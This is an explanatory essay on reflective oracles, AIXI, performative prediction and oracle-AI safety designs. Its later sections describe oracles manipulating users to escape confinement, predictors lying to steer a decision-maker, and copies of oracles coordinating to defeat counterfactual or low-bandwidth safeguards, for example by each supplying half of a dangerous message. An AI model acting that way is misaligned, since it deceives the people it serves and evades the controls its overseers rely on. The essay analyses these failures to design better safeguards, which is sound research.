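The language models in these experiments had to guess what another model would do from a score or a few facts about it. An ideally rational agent is supposed to deduce this, but two such agents that simulate each other never finish, like two programs that run each other. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to work out which of two cups his enemy has poisoned by reasoning about what the enemy expects him to conclude. Oesterheld's programs avoid the infinite regress by stopping at random. Reflective oracles are another way to avoid it, for agents that hold probabilistic beliefs about each other and learn from experience.

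### AIXI and the grain of truth

A Bayesian agent keeps a list of hypotheses about its environment, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence, is an agent of this kind. At each step, it takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. Its list contains every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, including every computable environment. Each environment ν starts with a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of its shortest description. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

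After a history h and an action a, AIXI expects the percept e with probability

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

Here w(ν | h) is the weight of ν after updating on h, and the sum runs over all environments on the list. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, usually discounting later rewards.

If the true environment is on AIXI's list of possible environments, its predictions converge to the truth. But AIXI is harder to compute than anything on that list, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is not on it. The guarantee therefore does not apply when two AIXIs meet, and they may never learn to predict each other.

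The same difficulty arises for Bayesian players in general. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied infinitely repeated games in which each player does what is best given its beliefs about the others. They proved that if every player gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies, the players learn to predict one another and end up close to a Nash equilibrium. They called this positive probability a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains a best response for any player whose beliefs range over the class.

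Small classes that contain their own best responses are easy to find. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such class consists of the strategies that cooperate up to some round t, or until anyone defects if that happens sooner, and defect from then on. A player who expects the opponent to use one of these strategies does best by using one too, perhaps planning to defect one round before the opponent does. But this class leaves out nearly every strategy an opponent might use. At the other extreme, the class of all strategies is too large for any prior to give each one a positive probability.

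Enlarging a small class step by step doesn't work either. If the first player's best response is missing from the second player's list, adding it changes the second player's beliefs. That might change the second player's best response to one that is missing from the first player's list. Economists proved several theorems suggesting that no large class could meet the condition.

### A device that answers questions about its own users

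Computer scientists often study uncomputable problems by imagining a program that can consult an oracle, a device that answers questions no program could answer alone. An ordinary oracle might determine whether a program eventually halts, but only if that program doesn't use the oracle itself. Answering the same question about programs that use the oracle requires a stronger oracle, and so on without end.

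Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided the hierarchy in 2015 with the reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. The programs may toss coins. A query names a program T, an input x and a threshold p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on x with a probability greater than p. Let P₁ be the probability that T outputs 1 and P₀ the probability that it outputs 0. An oracle is reflective if, for every T and x, there is a number q between P₁ and 1 − P₀ such that:

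- if p is less than q, the oracle answers yes;
- if p is greater than q, the oracle answers no;
- if p equals q, the oracle may answer at random, with any fixed probability of yes.

If T always halts with an output of 0 or 1, P₁ equals 1 − P₀, so q is the probability that T outputs 1. If T might run forever, q can take any value from P₁ to 1 − P₀. For example, if T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, q can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. In effect, the oracle divides the 0.2 probability of never stopping between the two outputs.

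Letting the oracle randomise prevents a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always said no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead says yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. The oracle may randomise only if this probability is exactly one half, so it must answer by tossing a fair coin, which is consistent with its rules.

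A more elaborate program could ask the oracle about itself with different thresholds, halving the range that contains q each time. Ten queries locate q to within about a thousandth, without running the program being asked about. But no number of queries can establish that q is exactly one half, so the program cannot detect when the oracle is randomising and exploit it.

### Why such an oracle exists

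Changing one answer can change what many programs do, so it isn't obvious that one set of answers can satisfy these conditions for every program at once. The existence proof is a fixed-point argument. It uses a procedure that takes any assignment of answer probabilities, works out what every program would do given those answers, and then works out which answers would be correct. A reflective oracle is an assignment that this procedure can return unchanged.

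The contrary program shows why the oracle must randomise. If r is below one half, the correct answer is yes, so r should be 1. If r is above one half, it should be 0. Without the third condition, the correct value would jump from 1 to 0 without ever matching r. The third condition allows any value when r is one half, so one half is itself a correct value. Fixed-point theorems like those John Nash used to prove that games have equilibria guarantee that correct values exist for all the queries together.

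That proof gave no method for finding the answers. In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converges to each answer probability. But the program gives no bound on the error of any guess, so a user never knows when it is safe to stop. Logical inductors are also impractically slow, but each of their prices can be computed in finite time. Other reflective oracles are not even limit-computable, because their answers about programs that never halt can encode arbitrary information.

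### From best responses to Nash equilibrium

An agent with a reflective oracle can work out a best response to agents that use the same oracle. It can estimate the value of each act to any precision, but it could go on refining its estimates forever if two acts are exactly equally good. So it uses the oracle to choose. Suppose the acts are A and B, with values V(A) and V(B) between 0 and 1. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

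½ [V(A) − V(B) + 1]

and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half. If A is better, the answer is yes and the agent takes A. If B is better, the answer is no and it takes B. If they tie, the oracle may randomise, and either act is optimal.

If every player chooses in this way, and each has a description of the others' programs, every player is making a best response to the rest. That is a Nash equilibrium. Matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, is a good test because neither player can safely be predictable. The first player wins 1 if the coins match and the second wins 1 if they differ. If the second player shows heads with probability h, heads is worth h to the first player and tails is worth 1 − h, so the formula gives

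½ [h − (1 − h) + 1] = h

The first player therefore asks whether the second shows heads more than half the time. If h were above one half, the first player would always show heads, and the second would respond by always showing tails, which makes h zero. If h were below one half, the first would always show tails and the second would always show heads, which makes h one. So h must be exactly one half, and by the same argument the first player also shows heads half the time. Neither program contains an instruction to be unpredictable, so all the randomness comes from the oracle.

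### Learning to play against unknown opponents

In this argument the players know each other's programs. Wyeth and colleagues drop that assumption to solve the grain of truth problem. They fix a reflective oracle and take the class of all strategies that a program with access to it can carry out, which includes every computable strategy. They then construct a single strategy that gives at least some fixed share of its probability to the behavior of each strategy in the class, so it can serve as a player's beliefs about an unknown opponent. A program with the oracle can compute both this strategy and the best response to it, so both belong to the class. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, Bayesian players in a known, infinitely repeated game then approach a Nash equilibrium. The 2016 paper had suggested this result without proving it.

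The older impossibility theorems don't apply here, for two different reasons. John Nachbar's theorem requires every randomising strategy in the class to have a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions the original takes with more than some minimum probability. The oracle class contains a strategy with no such counterpart. At step t, it queries the oracle about what the t-th program on a list of all deterministic programs would do, then does the opposite, so it differs from every deterministic program at some step.

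Dean Foster and Peyton Young's theorem is about games in which each player's payoffs are altered by a tiny random amount. In matching pennies, the two acts are then almost never worth exactly the same, so rational players don't randomise, and they can't predict each other while acting rationally. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their games have only computable payoffs, which rules out arbitrary alterations. They add that the oracle has freedom in assigning outputs to programs that never halt, and can use it to adjust the players' beliefs until the two acts are worth exactly the same. This answers the theorem, but it is a strange explanation of why players randomise, because the tie depends on how the oracle treats programs that never halt.

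If the players don't know the game either, Bayesian agents may never find good strategies, because an agent that thinks exploring is too dangerous won't explore. Agents can avoid this problem with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as though it were true, and then picks again. With a suitable oracle, agents that do this can be limit-computable. In any computable game, the probability that each agent is within any chosen margin of a best response approaches 1, even if the agents begin without knowing that other players exist. This result gives no bound on how long convergence takes.

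### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent may also be unsure what it will do later. AIXI compares complete plans for the future, which takes a lot of computation even to approximate. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own future actions from its past ones. It chooses only its next action, assuming that its later actions will match its predictions. Game-playing systems such as MuZero reduce computation in a similar way, by training a network to predict the result of a search.

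Once the agent has learned to predict a version of itself that plans one step ahead, adding another step amounts to planning two steps ahead. Repeating this can extend its planning to many steps. The method works only if the class of strategies the agent considers includes its own, and the original paper did not show that such a class exists. Wyeth and colleagues construct one with a reflective oracle.

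The proof that Self-AIXI eventually plans as well as AIXI also requires, roughly, that an untried action not leave the agent with a much worse prediction of its own later behaviour. Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody had shown that any class of strategies and environments satisfies this condition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that AIXI-style priors violate the corresponding condition for its own agents. Those agents do not need the condition if they plan further ahead as time goes on.

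Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. It treats its actions as evidence about its own strategy but not about anyone else's. AIXI is dualist in a stronger sense, because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its way of choosing. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. They examine the most direct way to make the agent part of the world it predicts, which they call joint AIXI. It uses one universal prior to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as though the same laws produced both.

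Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that returns the agent's last action, a 0 or a 1, as its reward. Although a person would soon notice this pattern, for some sequences of actions joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliably confident of it, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero. Under AIXI's own prior, that probability never falls below a fixed positive level, because the prior includes this environment.

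The proof uses actions that are as unhelpful as possible and follow no computable pattern. Joint AIXI might never choose such actions, so nobody knows whether it would fail in practice. The prior's probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 at each step lets the predictor learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness. They favour giving AIXI a reflective oracle, because its own actions then come from a process that it can learn to predict.

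### One's own choice as evidence about others

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a paper by researchers at Google, combines the two ideas. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a universe that generates both the agent's actions and everything it perceives, including the behaviour of other agents. The agent updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as on what it perceives, so its choice to cooperate can be evidence that a similar agent will cooperate too.

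This is EDT applied step by step. The researchers chose it over CDT because it makes more cooperation possible and because language models already estimate conditional probabilities of this kind. They left out FDT because they found it hard to formalise in this setting.

One of their examples shows how two such agents could discover that they are copies. The agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round. Mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. At the start, each agent gives a probability of α to the other being its exact copy. Otherwise, it thinks, the other's strategy is an independent draw from the same distribution as its own. Let m be the probability that a strategy drawn from this distribution would have defected in every round so far. If both agents have always defected, the probability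 that they are copies is now

b = α / (α + (1 − α) m)

Cooperating reduces an agent's payoff by 1 but adds 2 if its opponent is a copy and therefore cooperates too, so cooperating is better when b is above one half. Suppose α is 0.1. In the first round m is 1, so b is 0.1 and both agents defect. As they keep making the same move, m falls. If m reaches 0.05, b is about 0.69, and both agents start cooperating and never stop. If m never falls below 0.2, b never exceeds 0.36, and they defect forever.

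The outcome therefore depends on the prior. The researchers argue for a high α because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This argument is reasonable for exact copies but harder to apply to two models that share some training data and differ in other ways, because the prior would have to encode how alike they are. If the agents' beliefs about themselves and about others are independent, they behave like ordinary Bayesian players and Kalai and Lehrer's result applies again.

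The researchers define new kinds of equilibrium that allow copies to cooperate. These differ in what a player assumes about the other players when it considers acting differently.

| Equilibrium | Assumption about the other players | Can copies cooperate in a single round? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | They keep their strategies | No |
| Correlated | They keep following their own private signals | No |
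| Embedded | They may change too, in a way that all players agree on | Yes |
| Subjective embedded | Whatever the player's own beliefs imply, provided that actual play never contradicts them | Yes |

Embedded agents with a grain of truth come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games. If they also start with the same beliefs, they come close to an embedded equilibrium.

Once both agents are certain to cooperate, however, asking what would happen if one defected means conditioning on an event of probability zero, as in the five-and-ten problem. The researchers imagine that both agents defect with some small probability ε and otherwise both cooperate. An agent that defects can then infer that its copy has defected too, and this remains true as ε shrinks to zero. But one could equally imagine that only one agent defects with probability ε. It would then infer that the other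 still cooperates, and mutual cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. In an embedded equilibrium, nature or a designer determines which assumption applies, for instance through kinship or a rule that an agent plays against itself. The definition makes clear what follows from a given view of logical counterfactuals, but it doesn't determine which view an agent should take.

When agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring, subjective equilibria become far too easy to satisfy. The paper proves that any set of deterministic policies, in any environment, is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic, so it would never change and never learn that it was wrong. The same result holds for subjective Nash equilibria, so the problem comes from Bayesian learning without enough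 exploration, and treating one's choice as evidence doesn't solve it.

### The price of a shared oracle

All the agents in these results must consult the same reflective oracle, and many reflective oracles exist. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road, and each gets 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. By the same calculation as in matching pennies, each driver in effect asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to choose the left. Different reflective oracles can send both drivers left, send both right, or make each toss a coin, in which case they choose the same side only half the time. Whoever picks the oracle, rather than the drivers, therefore determines how well they coordinate.

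This assumes away most of the difficulty of bargaining between agents built by rival companies. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify the assumption in general. They think it is more natural when an agent is predicting itself, and speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The environment need not contain an oracle, as long as it behaves like something in the agents' class of hypotheses.

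The Google researchers offer an alternative called the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about the predictions of one universal mixture, an average over programs that can query those same predictions. Programs that run forever no longer add arbitrary probabilities to the mixture. But every agent that uses the oracle must have the same prior, and it can make only a bounded number of queries before each action, so it cannot plan infinitely far ahead. Agents with a reflective oracle don't have these restrictions.

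Neither device gives engineers an algorithm they can run. Real agents have limited computing power, so any chain of mutual prediction between them has to stop somewhere, and reflective oracles are one idealised model of where it stops. Wyeth and Hutter regard the assumption of unlimited computing power as the most serious limitation of reflective AIXI. An agent that can compute whatever it needs has nothing to gain from a faster algorithm, and they consider it an open question how such an agent would treat self-improvement.

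## Oracle AI: predictions that change what they predict

A reflective oracle has to give answers that are still correct once the programs consulting it have acted on them. A similar difficulty arises when people act on forecasts, including those from an oracle AI, the long-standing safety proposal to build systems that only answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed several ways of controlling such a system and judged that it might be safer than an AI free to act in the world, but still potentially dangerous.

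An oracle's answers affect the world. If an influential system forecasts high inflation, people may spend their savings before prices rise, and so push prices up. Choosing which forecast to publish is therefore an act, and a predictor that publishes whichever forecast will score best has a decision problem. This differs from Newcomb's problem, where the agent making the decision is separate from the predictor.

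### Why accuracy scores can reward false forecasts

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score that depends on the forecast and on what then happens. The rule is proper if forecasters can always maximise their expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if any other report does worse. Squared error is an example. A forecaster who reports probability p gets a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the event's true chance is q, the expected penalty is

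q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term (p − q)² measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is, from 0 for a certainty to 0.25 for a coin toss. If the forecast doesn't affect q, the forecaster can reduce only the inaccuracy, and does so by reporting q.

A prediction is performative if announcing it changes the chance of the predicted event. For example, publishing a forecast of p might make the event's true chance 0.1 + 0.6p. A forecaster penalized for inaccuracy can then also lower its penalty by making the event more predictable.

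| Forecast | True chance once published | Unpredictability | Inaccuracy | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

Only a forecast of 0.25 is still accurate after publication. But the expected error is 0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2p², which is lowest at p = 0. A predictor that minimises this error therefore reports that the event is impossible, even though it calculates that the event will then have a one-in-ten chance of happening.

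### How far the reports stray

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this problem arises for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error. For each rule, there are cases with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast scores better. They also show that if one draws the relationship between forecasts and outcomes at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except possibly where it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

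The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecast has. Let the slope be the amount by which the true chance rises for each unit of increase in the forecast, which is 0.6 in the example. Under squared error, if the best-scoring report lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

p − q = slope × (p − ½)

With a positive slope, the predictor exaggerates. Its reports are too low when they are below one half and too high when they are above it. If the true chance were 0.2 + 0.2p, the self-consistent forecast would still be 0.25, but the predictor would report about 0.17, which would make the true chance about 0.23. The error is at most half the slope, and it can reach that limit for slopes up to 0.5. At a slope of 0.5, a report may be wrong by 25 percentage points. At steeper slopes the worst error shrinks, because the true chance follows the published forecast more closely.

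The logarithmic rule, another strictly proper rule, scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Developers use it to train language models to predict text. Under this rule, the predictor's error is at most about 0.22 times the slope. A forecast of 0 would bring an infinite penalty if the event happened, so in the first example the predictor reports about 0.05, which makes the true chance about 0.13.

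Oesterheld and his co-authors also simulated squared-error forecasts over five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear relationships. The straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities averaged 0.10, roughly the result of moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another, and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. These are toy relationships, so the figures show only that sizeable errors can occur without a contrived example.

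With two outcomes and a known limit on the slope, a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a scoring rule whose penalty for a small misreport grows in proportion to e^(kp). The error is then at most the slope divided by k. For a slope of 0.6 and an error of at most 0.01, k has to be 60. The penalty for a small misreport is then about 22,000 times as large near a probability of two-thirds as near one half, so an AI system trained with this rule might forecast well only where the penalty is large. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the penalty must vary exponentially under any rule that achieves such accuracy. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

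Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers adding audits, with an expected fine that grows as the forecast moves away from the event's original probability. If that probability was 0.25 in the first example, an expected fine of 5(p − 0.25)² makes the predictor report about 0.22. Larger fines bring the report closer to 0.25, but under a strictly proper scoring rule no fine makes it exactly right unless the original probability is one half.

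The direction of the error also depends on how people react. If a confident election forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home, the best-scoring forecast is less extreme than the truth. Chan shows that paying the forecaster a fixed amount minus the fines would make honesty optimal, because the forecaster could gain only by reducing the fines. But the auditor must already have some idea of the true chance, and Chan does not know how to impose such fines on an algorithm.

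### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a counterfactual oracle, which is meant to remove the prediction's influence on the outcome instead of adjusting the score. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle wants above all to escape its confinement and that at least one of its possible answers would lead its users to release it.

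1. The oracle gives an answer. With some small probability, a random event hides the answer from everybody.
2. If the answer stays hidden, an automatic system waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.
3. If not, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do its users read the answer.

The oracle's reward depends only on the cases in which nobody reads its answer, so it reports what it expects to happen in those cases. A manipulative answer can't increase its reward, which is fixed at zero whenever someone reads the answer. In the causal diagrams of *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), the actual state of the world no longer affects the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that state.

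The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the public saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the trained oracle predicts 6, and the company earns 7.8 once the prediction is published. The self-consistent prediction, which would have come true when published, was 10.5. The oracle's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

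This can be an advantage when the question is about a danger. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acts on them. Suppose a dam has a 0.8 chance of failing if nobody issues a forecast, and publishing a forecast of p prompts repairs that reduce the chance to 0.8 − 0.7p. A counterfactual oracle reports 0.8, and the repairs reduce the chance to 0.24. The self-consistent forecast, about 0.47, is accurate but prompts less work, so the dam is almost twice as likely to fail.

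The design also limits what users can ask. An automatic system must be able to settle the question without anyone having read the oracle's answer. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody will test the treatment in the cases where the answer stays hidden. Users also cannot respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would foresee this and predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

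The variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* hides answers only inside the oracle's planning model, so users still receive every answer. The oracle's accuracy then depends on how well that model represents a world without its answers. Such a world becomes harder to model as the oracle becomes more useful. If a government consults the oracle every day, a day without an answer is unusual and has its own consequences.

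### Restricting what the oracle can say

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets the users read every answer but limits the oracle to a short list of answers, perhaps just yes and no. The designers must believe that none of these answers could bring about the oracle's release. The oracle must also maximize only its reward for the current question. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are safe individually but together make up a dangerous message.

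The users reward the oracle according to what happens after they read its answer. For example, they might ask which of n companies' shares will perform best. If the company the oracle names comes r-th, its reward is (n − r)/(n − 1), which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst. The users can even ask questions they couldn't define in advance. To decide which research project to support, they could fund the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then reward the oracle according to how much better they think its choice turned out.

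But a short answer can still make itself true. If investors buy whatever shares the oracle names, the oracle does best by naming the company whose share price its answer can push to the top. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. Users may find it hard to identify such questions without already knowing how people will react.

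### Settling on a self-consistent forecast

Another remedy is for the predictor to repeatedly adjust its forecast to match the event's chance, treating that chance as fixed each time. In the example where a forecast of p makes the true chance 0.1 + 0.6p, a predictor that starts at 0 moves to 0.1. That forecast raises the chance to 0.16, so the predictor moves there, then to 0.196, and so on towards 0.25. Each step closes 40% of the remaining gap.

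In much ordinary machine learning, the training method adjusts the forecast towards what happened after each outcome, without accounting for whether a different forecast would have changed that outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such methods can settle on self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. Prediction markets can also reach approximately self-consistent forecasts if each trader is too small to gain much by moving the price to influence the event.

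By contrast, training by trial and error, which tries many forecasts and reinforces those with the best average score, leads the predictor to report 0. Comparing many learning algorithms and keeping the ones with the highest total scores could have the same effect. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) raises a further worry about models trained only on historical data, which their forecasts could not influence. Such a model might learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score, and keep doing so after deployment, when its forecasts do have an influence.

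The two results correspond to different decision theories. An EDT predictor conditions on making each forecast and picks the one with the best expected score, so it reports 0. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a CDT predictor could stick only with a self-consistent forecast if it believed that it had no causal influence on the outcome, for example because the outcome depended on somebody else's prediction of its forecast. But publishing a forecast does causally influence the outcome, and a CDT predictor that understood this would also report 0. Training a predictor to follow CDT is therefore not enough to make it honest.

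There may also be several self-consistent forecasts. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of p makes the chance of a run

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. If the predictor repeatedly moves its forecast to the resulting chance, it ends at 0.1 from any starting point below 0.6 and at 0.9 from any starting point above it. An honest predictor may therefore cause a bank run because of where its training happened to start. If it instead chose among the three by squared error, it would reject 0.6 but be indifferent between 0.1 and 0.9, since both make the outcome equally predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues still prefer a method that does not choose among consistent forecasts in pursuit of a goal. The users could then restrict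 it to situations with a single, acceptable one.

Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a more ambitious plan for a predictor without goals. One part of the system would generate theories to explain its observations, and another would use these theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of their uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues suggest the system could serve as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. Because its forecast would determine whether the action took place, it is important that the system really has no preference about the outcome.

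### Forecasts that guide decisions

If a forecast affects events only through the decision of the person who reads it, that person can ask for a separate forecast for each option. Once an option is fixed, the forecast has no further effect on the outcome. This works only if the options are specific enough. Hudson describes a professor who asks which restaurant she would enjoy most but doesn't specify the dish, so a predictor could still influence what she orders.

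A predictor can also lie about one option to make a decision-maker choose another. Hudson takes an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm in which the decision-maker wants an outcome that has a 50% chance under option A and a 25% chance under option B. If the predictor reports both figures honestly, she picks A, and its expected score under the logarithmic rule is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, she picks B, and its expected score rises to 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56, because B is easier to predict, even though it is worse for her. She never tries A, so she never discovers the lie.

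Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honest forecasts from a single predictor advising someone who always picks the option with the best forecast. The decision-maker could instead give every option some chance of being chosen, but she would then risk choosing a terrible one. She could also let the predictor choose the option and reward it in proportion to how much she values the result. She would then have to state her values precisely, and the difficulty of doing that is one reason AI systems are hard to align.

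Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others. These payments always add up to zero. For each option, the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast, and she picks the option that then looks best. Suppose two predictors both claim that A has a 20% chance, so that she picks B. Their scores are equal, and each gets zero. If one of them reports 50% instead, she picks A, and that predictor's expected payment is

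ln 0.5 − (0.5 ln 0.2 + 0.5 ln 0.8) ≈ 0.22

A predictor therefore gains by exposing the other's lie, but not by making the outcome more predictable, because that raises both scores equally. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker picks the option she would prefer if she knew the true probabilities, and every predictor is honest about that option. Among rules that treat all outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The decision-maker can also search a million options with about 20 comparisons by repeatedly dividing the set in half.

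The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. The predictors also have no positive reason to be honest about the options the decision-maker rejects. She can give them one by choosing at random among the options she finds acceptable. Another decision rule, which always picks an option on which the predictors disagree, makes honesty strictly optimal for every option, but slight errors in their forecasts would then make her choice essentially random.

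Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, training the predictors in a way that accounted for their influence on the decision. With ordinary scoring, the predictors became very accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy continued to rise, and so did the decision-maker's results. Zero-sum scoring also reversed manipulation that predictors had already learned. It worked faster when the two forecasts came from slightly different versions of the network, which is some evidence that the method tolerates disagreement. Hudson has not yet shown that the method works with real-world data.

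### Predictors that coordinate with their copies

The zero-sum method relies on each predictor treating the other's forecast as fixed. This is questionable if the two are exact copies with the same information, because they always make the same forecast, and each scores zero whether they are honest or not. A predictor that followed FDT would take this into account, and the scheme would give it no reason either to be honest or to lie, so even a slight preference about the outcome could determine what it reported. Hudson's training method avoids the problem by calculating each adjustment as though the other forecast were fixed, but a capable predictor might still reason about its copy after training.

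Copies can also coordinate across different questions. Suppose two counterfactual oracles are copies, and each answer stays hidden with probability h, independently of the other. Each oracle could word its answer so that readers would act in ways that make the other oracle's question easier to answer. This wording lowers an oracle's own score by c if its answer stays hidden, and raises the other's score by b if the other's answer stays hidden while people read this one. On average, the wording therefore lowers an oracle's own score by hc and raises its copy's score by h(1 − h)b.

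This is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy whenever (1 − h)b is greater than c. Under CDT, each oracle should answer straightforwardly, because manipulating people on the other's behalf only lowers its own score, but under FDT both should manipulate. Neither oracle is trying to influence its own question, so the safeguard that works for a single counterfactual oracle does not apply.

Low-bandwidth oracles have a similar weakness. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who consider any message of up to five bits safe but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. The designers might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message that gets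 both released. If the oracles are copies, they could do this without communicating, since each could work out what the other would write.

Designers of counterfactual oracles could use a single random event to hide all the oracles' answers together. Each oracle would then be scored only when nobody had read the others' answers either, so manipulation would no longer help any of them. But the event would have to cover every similar oracle whose answers could affect the outcome, including those run by other companies and those built before the question is settled. If a question is settled within days, other oracles have less time to interfere, but many of the forecasts people most want are about the distant future.

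## The Löbian obstacle: proving that a successor is safe

The designers of a program that rewrites itself need some assurance about every later version as well as the first. The strictest kind of assurance is proof. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a machine that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help.

### The Gödel machine

The machine's initial program has two parts. One works on the task and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, what is known about the environment, and a utility function that accounts for computing time. The proof searcher tests pairs of a new program and a possible proof until it proves that switching to the new program now would bring more utility than keeping the current one. The machine then runs the new program, which may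 replace any of the old software, including the proof searcher.

Carrying on with the current program includes carrying on with the search, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting for another rewrite, which might be a larger improvement. Schmidhuber's theorem to this effect assumes that the axioms are consistent. The machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove, but this does not worry him, because he thinks humans could not do much in such cases either.

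He says that some changes may be easy to justify, such as doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. *Clarification of AI Reflection Problem*, an essay on LessWrong, finds a very similar change, a faster proof checker, hard to justify. A version with a faster checker gets through more proofs, so it may make rewrites that the current version would never have reached. The current version cannot inspect these rewrites beforehand. It can prove only that the new version will have a proof that each one helps. That would satisfy a person who trusts the axioms, but the machine cannot prove that its axioms are consistent. The essay concludes only that a Gödel machine would need some justification other than the obvious one, and does not rule out self-improvement.

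### What the first agent has to prove

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied this problem in a simpler setting. An agent has a goal, G, and performs an act only if it has proved in a formal system T that the act leads to G. One of its possible acts is to build a successor with the same goal, rule and formal system. They called such agents "tiling" if each would approve building another much like itself, as in a repeating pattern of tiles.

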